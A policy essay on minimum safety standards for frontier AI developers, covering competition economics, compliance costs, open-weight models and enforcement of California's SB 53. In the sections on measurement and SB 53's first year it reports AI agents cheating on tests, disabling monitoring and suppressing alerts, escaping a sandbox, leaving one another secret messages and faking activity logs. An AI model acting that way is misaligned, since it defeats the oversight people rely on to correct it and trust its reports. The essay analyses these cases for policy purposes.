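*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) assumes instead that buyers can see quality, that better quality requires a larger fixed investment, and that companies compete on price. Companies then choose different qualities partly to avoid a price war. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality company to improve. The leader also improves to stay ahead, but the gap narrows and competition intensifies. Prices fall relative to quality, and every buyer is better off. Ronnen notes that the case for a standard is stronger if quality also benefits people who don't buy the product, as safety does.

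The result changes if companies compete by choosing how much to sell. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, found that even a mild standard then lowers total welfare. Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, set out a two-company version. Its equations give these changes from the unregulated market:

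| | Standard a third above the weaker company's quality | Standard that drives the weaker company out |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit | 21% lower | 60% higher |
| Weaker company's profit | 10% lower | None left |
| Buyers' benefit | 8% higher | 22% lower |
| Total for all three | 2% lower | Almost unchanged |

In this model, the leader loses from a moderate standard but gains from one that eliminates its rival, which happens when the standard is set above about twice the rival's original quality. A legislature worried about competition should therefore focus more on whether the remaining rivals could afford to meet the standard than on whether a large company supports it.

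AI developers resemble both kinds of competitor. They can change their prices quickly, but the data centres that limit how much they can sell take years to build. Napel and Oldehaver also show that a standard can make it harder for companies to collude on quantities, and this benefit might outweigh the 2% loss. None of these calculations includes the benefit to people who would otherwise die in a catastrophe.

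A separate concern is that minimum standards could reduce innovation. Garella's *Are "innocuous" Minimum Quality Standards really innocuous?* (2004) found that a standard can reduce research even if every product already meets it. In his model, when the leader improves its product, the weaker company responds by cutting quality, which makes the leader's investment more profitable. A standard prevents that cut, so the leader invests less. The result depends on only the leader being able to do research, and Garella presents it as a counter-example, not as evidence that standards are a mistake. McCannon's *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation* assumes that innovation is uncertain and finds that a standard raises the expected quality of the worse product but can lower that of the better one.

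The model most relevant to safety frameworks may be the one in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998). In the model, a leading company that commits to a level of quality before the regulator acts can induce the regulator to set a weaker standard, which lowers welfare. A later version, *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*, warns about long delays between a law and its detailed rules. Frontier developers wrote their frameworks years before any law required them, and the 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act would give them more time to establish practices that officials might hesitate to overturn.

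### Privacy law and meat inspection

The best recent evidence on regulation and market concentration comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside companies that supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. Sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

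*European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months. Google gained a significant share of the market, while most other suppliers lost share. The evidence on websites' audiences is less consistent. *The Impact of Privacy Laws on Online User Behavior* (2021) found that less popular sites suffered more, and that the resulting concentration was still visible after 18 months. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (2024) also found that small sites were vulnerable, but the damage did not decrease steadily with site size.

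The most worrying study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), looked at market entry using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. It found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to disappear and that the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the missing apps might have been worthless, but the number of successful newcomers also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. The same summary says that apps became less intrusive, so the law achieved part of its purpose.

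These studies show that a rule can increase concentration without anyone intending it. They don't show how large the effect would be in frontier AI, because the GDPR applied to a very large number of small businesses, while the frontier laws cover a handful of companies. Still, just as websites chose which suppliers to keep under the GDPR, a bank or hospital might prefer an AI developer with an official audit. A small developer exempt from the audit could then lose customers, even though it would avoid the cost of being audited.

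Critics of AI regulation often cite the American meat industry as a parallel. According to Malone News, a partisan newsletter, the large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to European countries that distrusted American meat. When Congress strengthened inspection in 1906, the packers fought mainly over who would pay. They won, and the Treasury kept paying the inspectors. The economist Patrick Newman, whom the newsletter cites, argues that the law also extended compliance costs to their smaller competitors.

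The historian Gabriel Kolko made much the same case in 1963. The packers supported inspection, but they resisted the stricter version of the 1906 bill, and Congress dropped its requirement to put dates on cans. The law applied only to meat sold across state lines or abroad, and it exempted retail butchers and farmers who slaughtered their own animals, so many of the smallest businesses escaped it. The economic historian Gary Libecap found that small local slaughterers had helped bring about the 1891 inspections by claiming that the Chicago beef taking their customers was diseased. Large and small companies each tried to use safety rules against the other, while the public had good reason to want cleaner meat.

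### What compliance would cost a frontier developer

Existing estimates suggest that paperwork is cheap for companies of this size. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on this, or about 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports estimates from three language models, which ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours. Industry groups thought the official figure was much too low.

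Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, later used a similar method to estimate how long compliance with New York's RAISE Act would take. The estimate was 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, roughly the work of one full-time employee. At $100 an hour, 2,810 hours would cost $281,000, less than 0.06% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. The estimate is weak evidence because it came from a language model, but even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be under 0.6% of revenue.

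Some estimates for Europe are higher. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost, and another that it could add up to €400,000 for some systems. Neither is specific to frontier models. For a model that cost $300 million, 17% would be $51 million, more than 100 times the other estimate.

Complying with the state laws costs little, partly because they require so little. A regulatory floor would require actual safeguards, which affect competition in different ways. OpenAI's monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Because that expense grows with the amount of work, it puts a small developer at little disadvantage. Protection against theft burdens small developers more, because a state-backed hacker is no easier to stop at a small company. If adequate security cost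 $100 million a year, it would take 0.5% of revenue from a company earning $20 billion and 20% from one earning $500 million. The objection is therefore stronger against the standards that safety advocates want than against existing laws.

### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

Malone News accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of seeking regulation that would shut out competitors. Townhall likewise warns that new federal rules could create an oligopoly. Michael Hiltzik makes almost the opposite complaint in his Los Angeles Times column *Of course the government should regulate AI*. He supports regulation but thinks the companies accept only rules they design themselves, which are too weak to restrain them. He also fears that industry would dominate CAISI, the testing office that OpenAI wants as the main regulator, because nearly every AI company belongs to a related standards consortium.

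The companies' record supports Hiltzik's complaint better. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked for amendments to weaken the state's power to enforce the bill before any harm had occurred, got some of them, and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. It supported the lighter SB 53 a year later. Its 2026 draft for a federal law would bar the Commerce Department from ever setting safety standards for developers. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would probably ask for demanding standards that only it could meet.

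OpenAI's support for mandatory testing before release better fits the accusation that large companies want rules that shut out competitors. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI has both genuine safety concerns and a business interest, since official reviews would favour large, well-funded developers. But under OpenAI's blueprint, a failed test would not block a release, so testing would burden newcomers without keeping them out of the market.

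Political spending shows that the companies care about the rules, but it doesn't show which rules they would get. Malone News reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the political group Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which has campaigned for stronger rules than those in Anthropic's draft. But a group funded by AI billionaires spent more than $1 million against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, when he ran for Congress, while Anthropic's political arm spent $450,000 defending him. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that one industry group spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025.

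A company's support for regulation is poor evidence of capture by itself, because the theory of capture and the argument from competition both predict it. Under the argument from competition, developers ask for a rule that binds their rivals so that each can be careful without falling behind. The two explanations differ in the content of the rule they predict. A company that wants a fair floor should accept obligations that are expensive for itself, let officials tighten them later, and agree to spare or subsidise small rivals. Anthropic's June framework exempts small developers, which counts against the accusation that the company wants to exclude them. Its draft would also ban official standards and override state laws, which supports the accusation that Anthropic wants to limit its own obligations.

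### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run or alter it. Businesses use such models to avoid depending on a large developer, and researchers use them to study how models work. The developer can't withdraw a downloaded copy, watch what its user does, or stop the user from training the safeguards away.

Many proposed safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If a standard required monitoring of users, a working shutdown switch or filters that withstand 500 hours of attack, an open-weight developer could not meet it, even with a cheaper audit or a longer deadline. For a model with dangerous abilities, such a standard would amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

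The loss to competition could be large, because open-weight models limit what the leading companies can charge. The Decoder notes that Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen trail the leaders only slightly and cost far less, and that compulsory reviews could severely restrict them or shut them out of the American market. If the law applied its strictest safeguards to any model that could complete a simulated network attack, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, open-weight developers that caught up with GPT-5.5 would have to stop publishing their best models or make them worse at hacking, while OpenAI could go on selling access to its own.

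The AI Alliance, whose founders include Meta and IBM, used this concern to oppose the original RAISE Act, saying the act would threaten open-source development and limit access to American models. Large companies can evidently use the interests of small developers to argue against regulation, as well as using safety to argue for it. The act did cover some smaller models derived from large ones, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. A student adapting a published model would have been exempt, but might have had fewer models to adapt.

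Supporters of a floor can reply that the same limit on risk should apply to everyone, and that some products can't meet it. If a published model would help a terrorist kill millions of people, the harm is the same whether its developer is large or small. This reply is good where the danger is real and releasing the weights would add to it. It is weak if a standard requires a particular method, such as monitoring, when another would be just as safe. An open-weight developer might leave dangerous biology out of the training data so that the model never learns it. A fair standard would let the developer prove that this works, even after outsiders try to teach the model the missing material.

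Eden (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, points out that New York has no practical way to compel a Chinese developer with no American presence to comply. If American open-weight developers had to withhold their models while Chinese developers kept publishing theirs, the rule would protect the Chinese developers, not OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Exempting and helping small companies

The simplest answer to the objection is to exempt small companies. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that exceed both the computing threshold and $500 million in revenue, though Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that the law put start-ups at a disadvantage. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had passed the computing threshold at the time. New York's amended law applies to a handful of companies, according to Bloomberg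 Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

Training costs already exclude most newcomers, and a start-up that has raised $300 million to train a frontier model will not abandon the plan over $281,000 in compliance costs. This reply works for disclosure laws, but not for a $100 million security requirement, which would add a third to the cost of entry. High training costs also do not justify adding another barrier, especially if those costs are falling. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million today would cost $25 million in four years, and a threshold set at a fixed amount of computing would apply to much smaller companies.

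Better methods create the opposite problem, because they let a small company build a dangerous model without crossing a fixed computing threshold. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's limited scope but raises the same concern about the threshold. Exempting companies by size would then address the objection about competition but leave the public unprotected. Revenue thresholds can also distort companies' decisions. A developer earning $490 million might delay its growth, or sell itself to a larger company that already has a compliance department, if crossing the revenue threshold would cost it $50 million a year.

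A legislature could avoid some of this by basing duties on what a model can do and charging developers according to their size. Every developer would have to run a short, standard test for dangerous abilities. Most small models would show none, and their developers would face no further duties. The government could provide the test free, as the Treasury provided meat inspectors, and set itself a deadline to respond so that a start-up wouldn't run out of cash while waiting for a review. Large developers could pay for the system through a levy on revenue.

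California's SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give start-ups and academic researchers free or low-cost access, according to Mintz (2025). The cluster is still only a plan, and a report on its design and funding is due by January 1, 2027, according to National Law Review. It could help newcomers train and test models, but it would not pay for guards, security engineers or round-the-clock monitoring.

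Those costs would fall on any start-up whose model turned out to be dangerous. The start-up could rent secure computing from a larger company instead of building its own, but the companies best able to provide it include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also sell AI models. A law that relied on this solution would need to stop them from refusing or overcharging competitors.

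## The objection that minimum standards would not bind in practice

Minimum standards can protect the public, or burden a start-up, only if companies actually have to meet them. That could go wrong in five ways. The standard may be too low to change what companies do. Compliance may be impossible to measure. The inspector may be weak or may depend on the company. The rule may arrive late, or a court may strike it down. Developers may do the dangerous work where the law doesn't reach. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so there is now some evidence about how a frontier AI law works in practice.

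### A standard that is too low

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule can leave products less safe than no rule, even though companies are free to do more than it requires. In the paper's model, a base developer builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safe up to a point. A downstream firm then adapts it for one use, such as a medical chatbot, and can make it safer. The two firms agree in advance how to split the revenue. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each firm pays for the safety it adds.

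Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in $100 million, and adding safety costs $100 million times the square of the amount added. The paper's equations then give these results:

| Minimum standard | Base developer adds | Downstream firm adds | Final safety | Base developer's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
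| 0.49 for the downstream firm | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | $24.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 0.5 for the base developer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | $12.5 million | $31.25 million |
| 0.5 for the base developer, 1 for the downstream firm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | $25 million | $25 million |

Without a rule, each firm adds only 0.25, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The base developer adds its 0.25 because its profit would fall to $12.5 million if it added nothing. The downstream firm would still add only 0.25, and the base developer's savings would not make up for the revenue lost on a poorer product.

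A standard of 0.49 for the downstream firm removes that pressure. The base developer no longer needs to add any safety, because the downstream firm must reach 0.49 by itself or sell nothing. Reaching it costs $24 million, just less than the downstream firm's $24.5 million share, so complying is still worthwhile. The base developer collects the same share and spends nothing, and customers get a slightly less safe product than before.

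In this example, any downstream standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and a standard of 0.38 would cut it by about a quarter. A standard below 0.375 would change nothing, and one of 0.5 or more could not reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some weak downstream standard reduces safety.

Adequate standards for both firms make both better off. In the last row of the table, revenue doubles and each firm's profit rises by a third. A rule that binds both firms achieves this, whereas they couldn't get there by exchanging promises. Once the base developer had added 0.5, the downstream firm would earn more by stopping at 0.75 than by going on to 1, and the base developer would be left with $12.5 million. Expecting this, the base developer wouldn't add 0.5 in the first place.

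The study is mainly a warning against regulating only the uses of AI and not the underlying models. SB 53 and the main federal proposals impose duties on model developers, so this kind of backfiring is not a strong objection to them.

Both results also assume that the market rewards safety. That is reasonable for a medical chatbot that might recommend the wrong dose, but much less reasonable for precautions against catastrophe, which mostly protect people other than the customer. If customers paid nothing extra for safety, neither firm would add any without a rule. A weak rule then couldn't make the product less safe, and a strict one couldn't raise profits. A low standard for catastrophic risk is therefore more likely to be useless than harmful, unless it overrides a stronger one.

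### Compliance that nobody can measure

A demanding standard also fails if the regulator can't tell who meets it. Test results are weak evidence if models recognise the tests, as they increasingly do, or cheat on them. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites METR's finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. One model, told to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

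The same problem affects monitoring outside tests. According to the Associated Press, California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites a report by OpenAI that agents running inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. The suit also cites OpenAI's later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

Car regulators have faced a similar problem. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust fumes on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. The developer in the 2% release could therefore be honest and still underestimate the risk.

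Some safeguards are easier to check because they don't depend on how the model behaves. An inspector can find out whether a test computer has a route to the internet, how many employees can copy the weights, and how long staff take to shut down a run. These checks aren't perfect either, since OpenAI's models escaped through a vulnerability nobody knew about. But an inspector can hire people to attack the sandbox before a dangerous model goes into it, and require monitoring that would catch an escape quickly. For now, minimum standards of this kind would be far easier to enforce than standards that depended on a model's test results.

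### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 requires much less than a floor would, yet people have disagreed about compliance almost from the start. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety framework, and therefore the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards that the company's framework required to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

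OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company also said it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the wording was unambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

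In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, California's AI safety law. In the framework it published in May to comply with the law, OpenAI said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had assessed these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. If a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

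The Hugging Face breach raised the separate question of whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report it. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

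Arnold and Llerena had found the legal question harder, since SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer and nobody is hurt. Later in August, outside investigators reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI. But SB 53 also requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which would be difficult to prove after an attack that did limited damage. Arnold and Llerena object that a company must already understand an incident to know whether to report it, when the purpose of reporting is to gain that understanding.

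The state has relied on older laws instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on October 1, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, and no court had ruled on the case when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described it. The state does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December.

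One watchdog made both accusations about frameworks, both against the same company, and no court has tested them. But they suggest that a company's duty to follow its own policy is hard to enforce, because the company wrote the policy and can say what it meant. A rule written by the state would leave companies less room to reinterpret it, though lawyers would still argue about its meaning.

SB 53's defenders can reply that the law is working as intended. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes it as a way to produce evidence for later policies. In September, The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises because the law had made the company publish them. Ziosi and colleagues still want California to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

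After the breach, even OpenAI proposed strengthening SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Governor Newsom went further on November 18, when he published recommendations from a group of experts. Under these, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and widen incident reporting. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reported. If adopted, these proposals would address most of the gaps that the law's first year exposed.

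### Inspectors who depend on the company

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a company chooses and pays its own auditor. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than honest measurements usually cost, so some auditors were probably inventing their figures.

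The experiment covered 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate that covered the cost of the work.
- An independent agency repeated about a fifth of the readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

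Under the existing system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were only just below it. The changes cut these false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would make a plant in the middle of the ranking cleaner than about 58% of the others. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

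Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their results don't show which mattered most. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors. Still, the old Gujarat system resembles the audits that AI laws propose. In Illinois, too, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. A legislature could copy the experiment by having an agency assign evaluators, paying them from a levy on developers, and sending a second team to repeat some of the tests.

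Random assignment of auditors and repeat checks of their work would work less well for AI than for pollution. A second team can measure the same chimney and compare the numbers, but it can't check an opinion about a company's governance as easily. Random assignment also does less to make evaluators independent if only a few organisations can do the work and all of them hope for contracts from the same five developers.

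The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how depending on a company's permission can limit outside investigators. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the incident only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, though the company had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated the incident. They produced a useful report and openly described these limits, which an inspector with a legal right of access wouldn't have had to accept.

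Government inspectors are more independent of developers, but there may be too few of them. OpenAI released at least six models in the first eleven months of 2026. If five developers each kept up that pace, an agency would have more than 30 releases a year to test. If each release took a team of ten six weeks, the agency would need at least four teams, or 40 specialists, in addition to any staff who examined unreleased models or investigated incidents. At $400,000 a year each, including equipment, the 40 specialists would cost $16 million a year.

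In 2024 Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, up to $10 million. Anthropic's contract with Accenture for outside evaluation is worth an average of $200 million a year. Even if CAISI's budget had grown fivefold since 2024, it would be a quarter of what one developer pays one evaluator. A think tank estimates that the European AI Office needs at least 160 people, which is also modest by the industry's standards. A small levy on developers could pay for a capable regulator, though it would still have to compete with those developers for staff.

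Governments can depend on companies too. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI investment helped turn California's budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. About half of that investment was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. California therefore has a reason to be lenient with both companies, although it did sue OpenAI.

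### Rules that arrive late or fail in court

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after the president signed it. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release nine or ten more models in that time. Officials would need some of that time to hire specialists and write sensible standards. But requirements to contain models during tests and to report escapes need much less preparation, and Congress could make them take effect within weeks.

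Vetoes also delay regulation. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He has an interest in saying so, but his claim is plausible because the bill required developers to take reasonable care before they started training. Newsom's office replies that he signed SB 53 a year later and that the state designed that law to be updated as threats change.

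Developers can challenge a law in court, and the most serious constitutional challenge to an American limit on model releases would probably rest on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did, not what it expressed.

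Courts have not settled how far these cases apply to a model's weights, so the risk from a free speech challenge depends on what a statute restricts. A licence requirement for publishing weights is the most exposed, since this looks most like publishing code. Rules on selling access to a running model are less exposed, because selling access is closer to providing a service. Rules on security, on containing models during tests and on internal use mainly govern conduct, so a challenge to them would be weak.

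If a court treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing system would probably need the protections that the Supreme Court required of film censors in 1965. Censors had to decide quickly, go to court promptly, and prove that the film was unprotected. A system that kept a model off the market until officials approved it, with no deadline for their decision, would be hard to defend under that standard. An emergency order that lapsed within days unless a judge extended it would be much easier to defend.

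Disclosure duties can also be open to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. An AI company could argue that a duty to publish a safety framework likewise forces it to state opinions on a controversial subject. The state could more easily require companies to report facts about tests and incidents.

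State laws face a further challenge because the Constitution limits how far a state may burden trade with other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. That decision helps a state restrict models sold to its own residents, but it helps less with controlling experiments in a data centre elsewhere.

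In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A federal floor would avoid disputes about state power, but not about free speech. Legislators at either level can draft each duty to stand alone, so that the rules on containment survive if a court strikes down the limit on releases.

### Work that the law doesn't reach

A developer can't escape a rule on sales, such as the EU's AI Act, by moving its headquarters. It could more easily escape a rule on training or internal use by doing that work in a country without one. Congress could extend the rule to American companies' subsidiaries and data centres abroad. It would struggle to bind a company that had become fully foreign and sold nothing in the United States, but avoiding a safety test this way would mean giving up the company's largest market.

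Unreleased models are a more immediate gap. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own best models, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. They also point out that if a company has to report on internal use only when it has carried out a risk assessment, and no law specifies what an assessment must contain, it has an incentive to avoid reporting by assessing less. SB 53 has this weakness because it requires summaries of whatever assessments a developer makes. A legislature could fix it by requiring a minimum assessment on a fixed schedule.

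Some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, even though the federal government would lead the response to a national security threat. A change in the law would fix this too. Modest international cooperation is also possible. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, so American officials could learn what European inspectors find.

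Chinese developers are the hardest group to reach. An American law could keep their products off the American market and stop American companies from hosting their models, but it couldn't stop people from downloading published weights or control what a laboratory in Beijing did with an unreleased model. Wiener himself says it is too late to contain open models, because anyone can already download and alter many of them, including ones from overseas.

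Opponents of a floor often add that it would let China take the lead. Whether it would depends on what the floor requires. Suppose American developers are six months ahead. If each new model spends a month in testing while work continues on the next one, the lead in released models shrinks to five months and stays there. If a rule instead slowed American progress by 25 percent, the lead would disappear after two years, assuming Chinese developers kept their pace. Containment, security and testing requirements mostly cause a fixed delay, as in the first case. Better security could even protect the lead by making American model weights harder to steal.

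Minimum standards that bind only American companies would still be worth having, because they would reduce the dangers those companies create. The models that broke into Hugging Face were American, and so were the models in the other intrusions that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed. But if a Chinese model with no safeguards could do the same damage as an American one, restricting only the American model would do little to protect the public.

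Better drafting, more money and more independent inspectors could fix many of the other failures, but they can't make one country's law apply in another. A floor that covered every dangerous model would need an agreement that included China. According to Forlini, Sam Altman called in September for the American government to help coordinate a treaty with China to slow AI development. China would have its own reasons to consider one, since an engineered virus would spread there too.

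Such a treaty would face a harder version of the measurement problem. Each side would want proof that the other was complying but would not want foreign inspectors near its own best models. A large data centre is hard to hide, but from outside, a forbidden training run may look much like ordinary commercial work.
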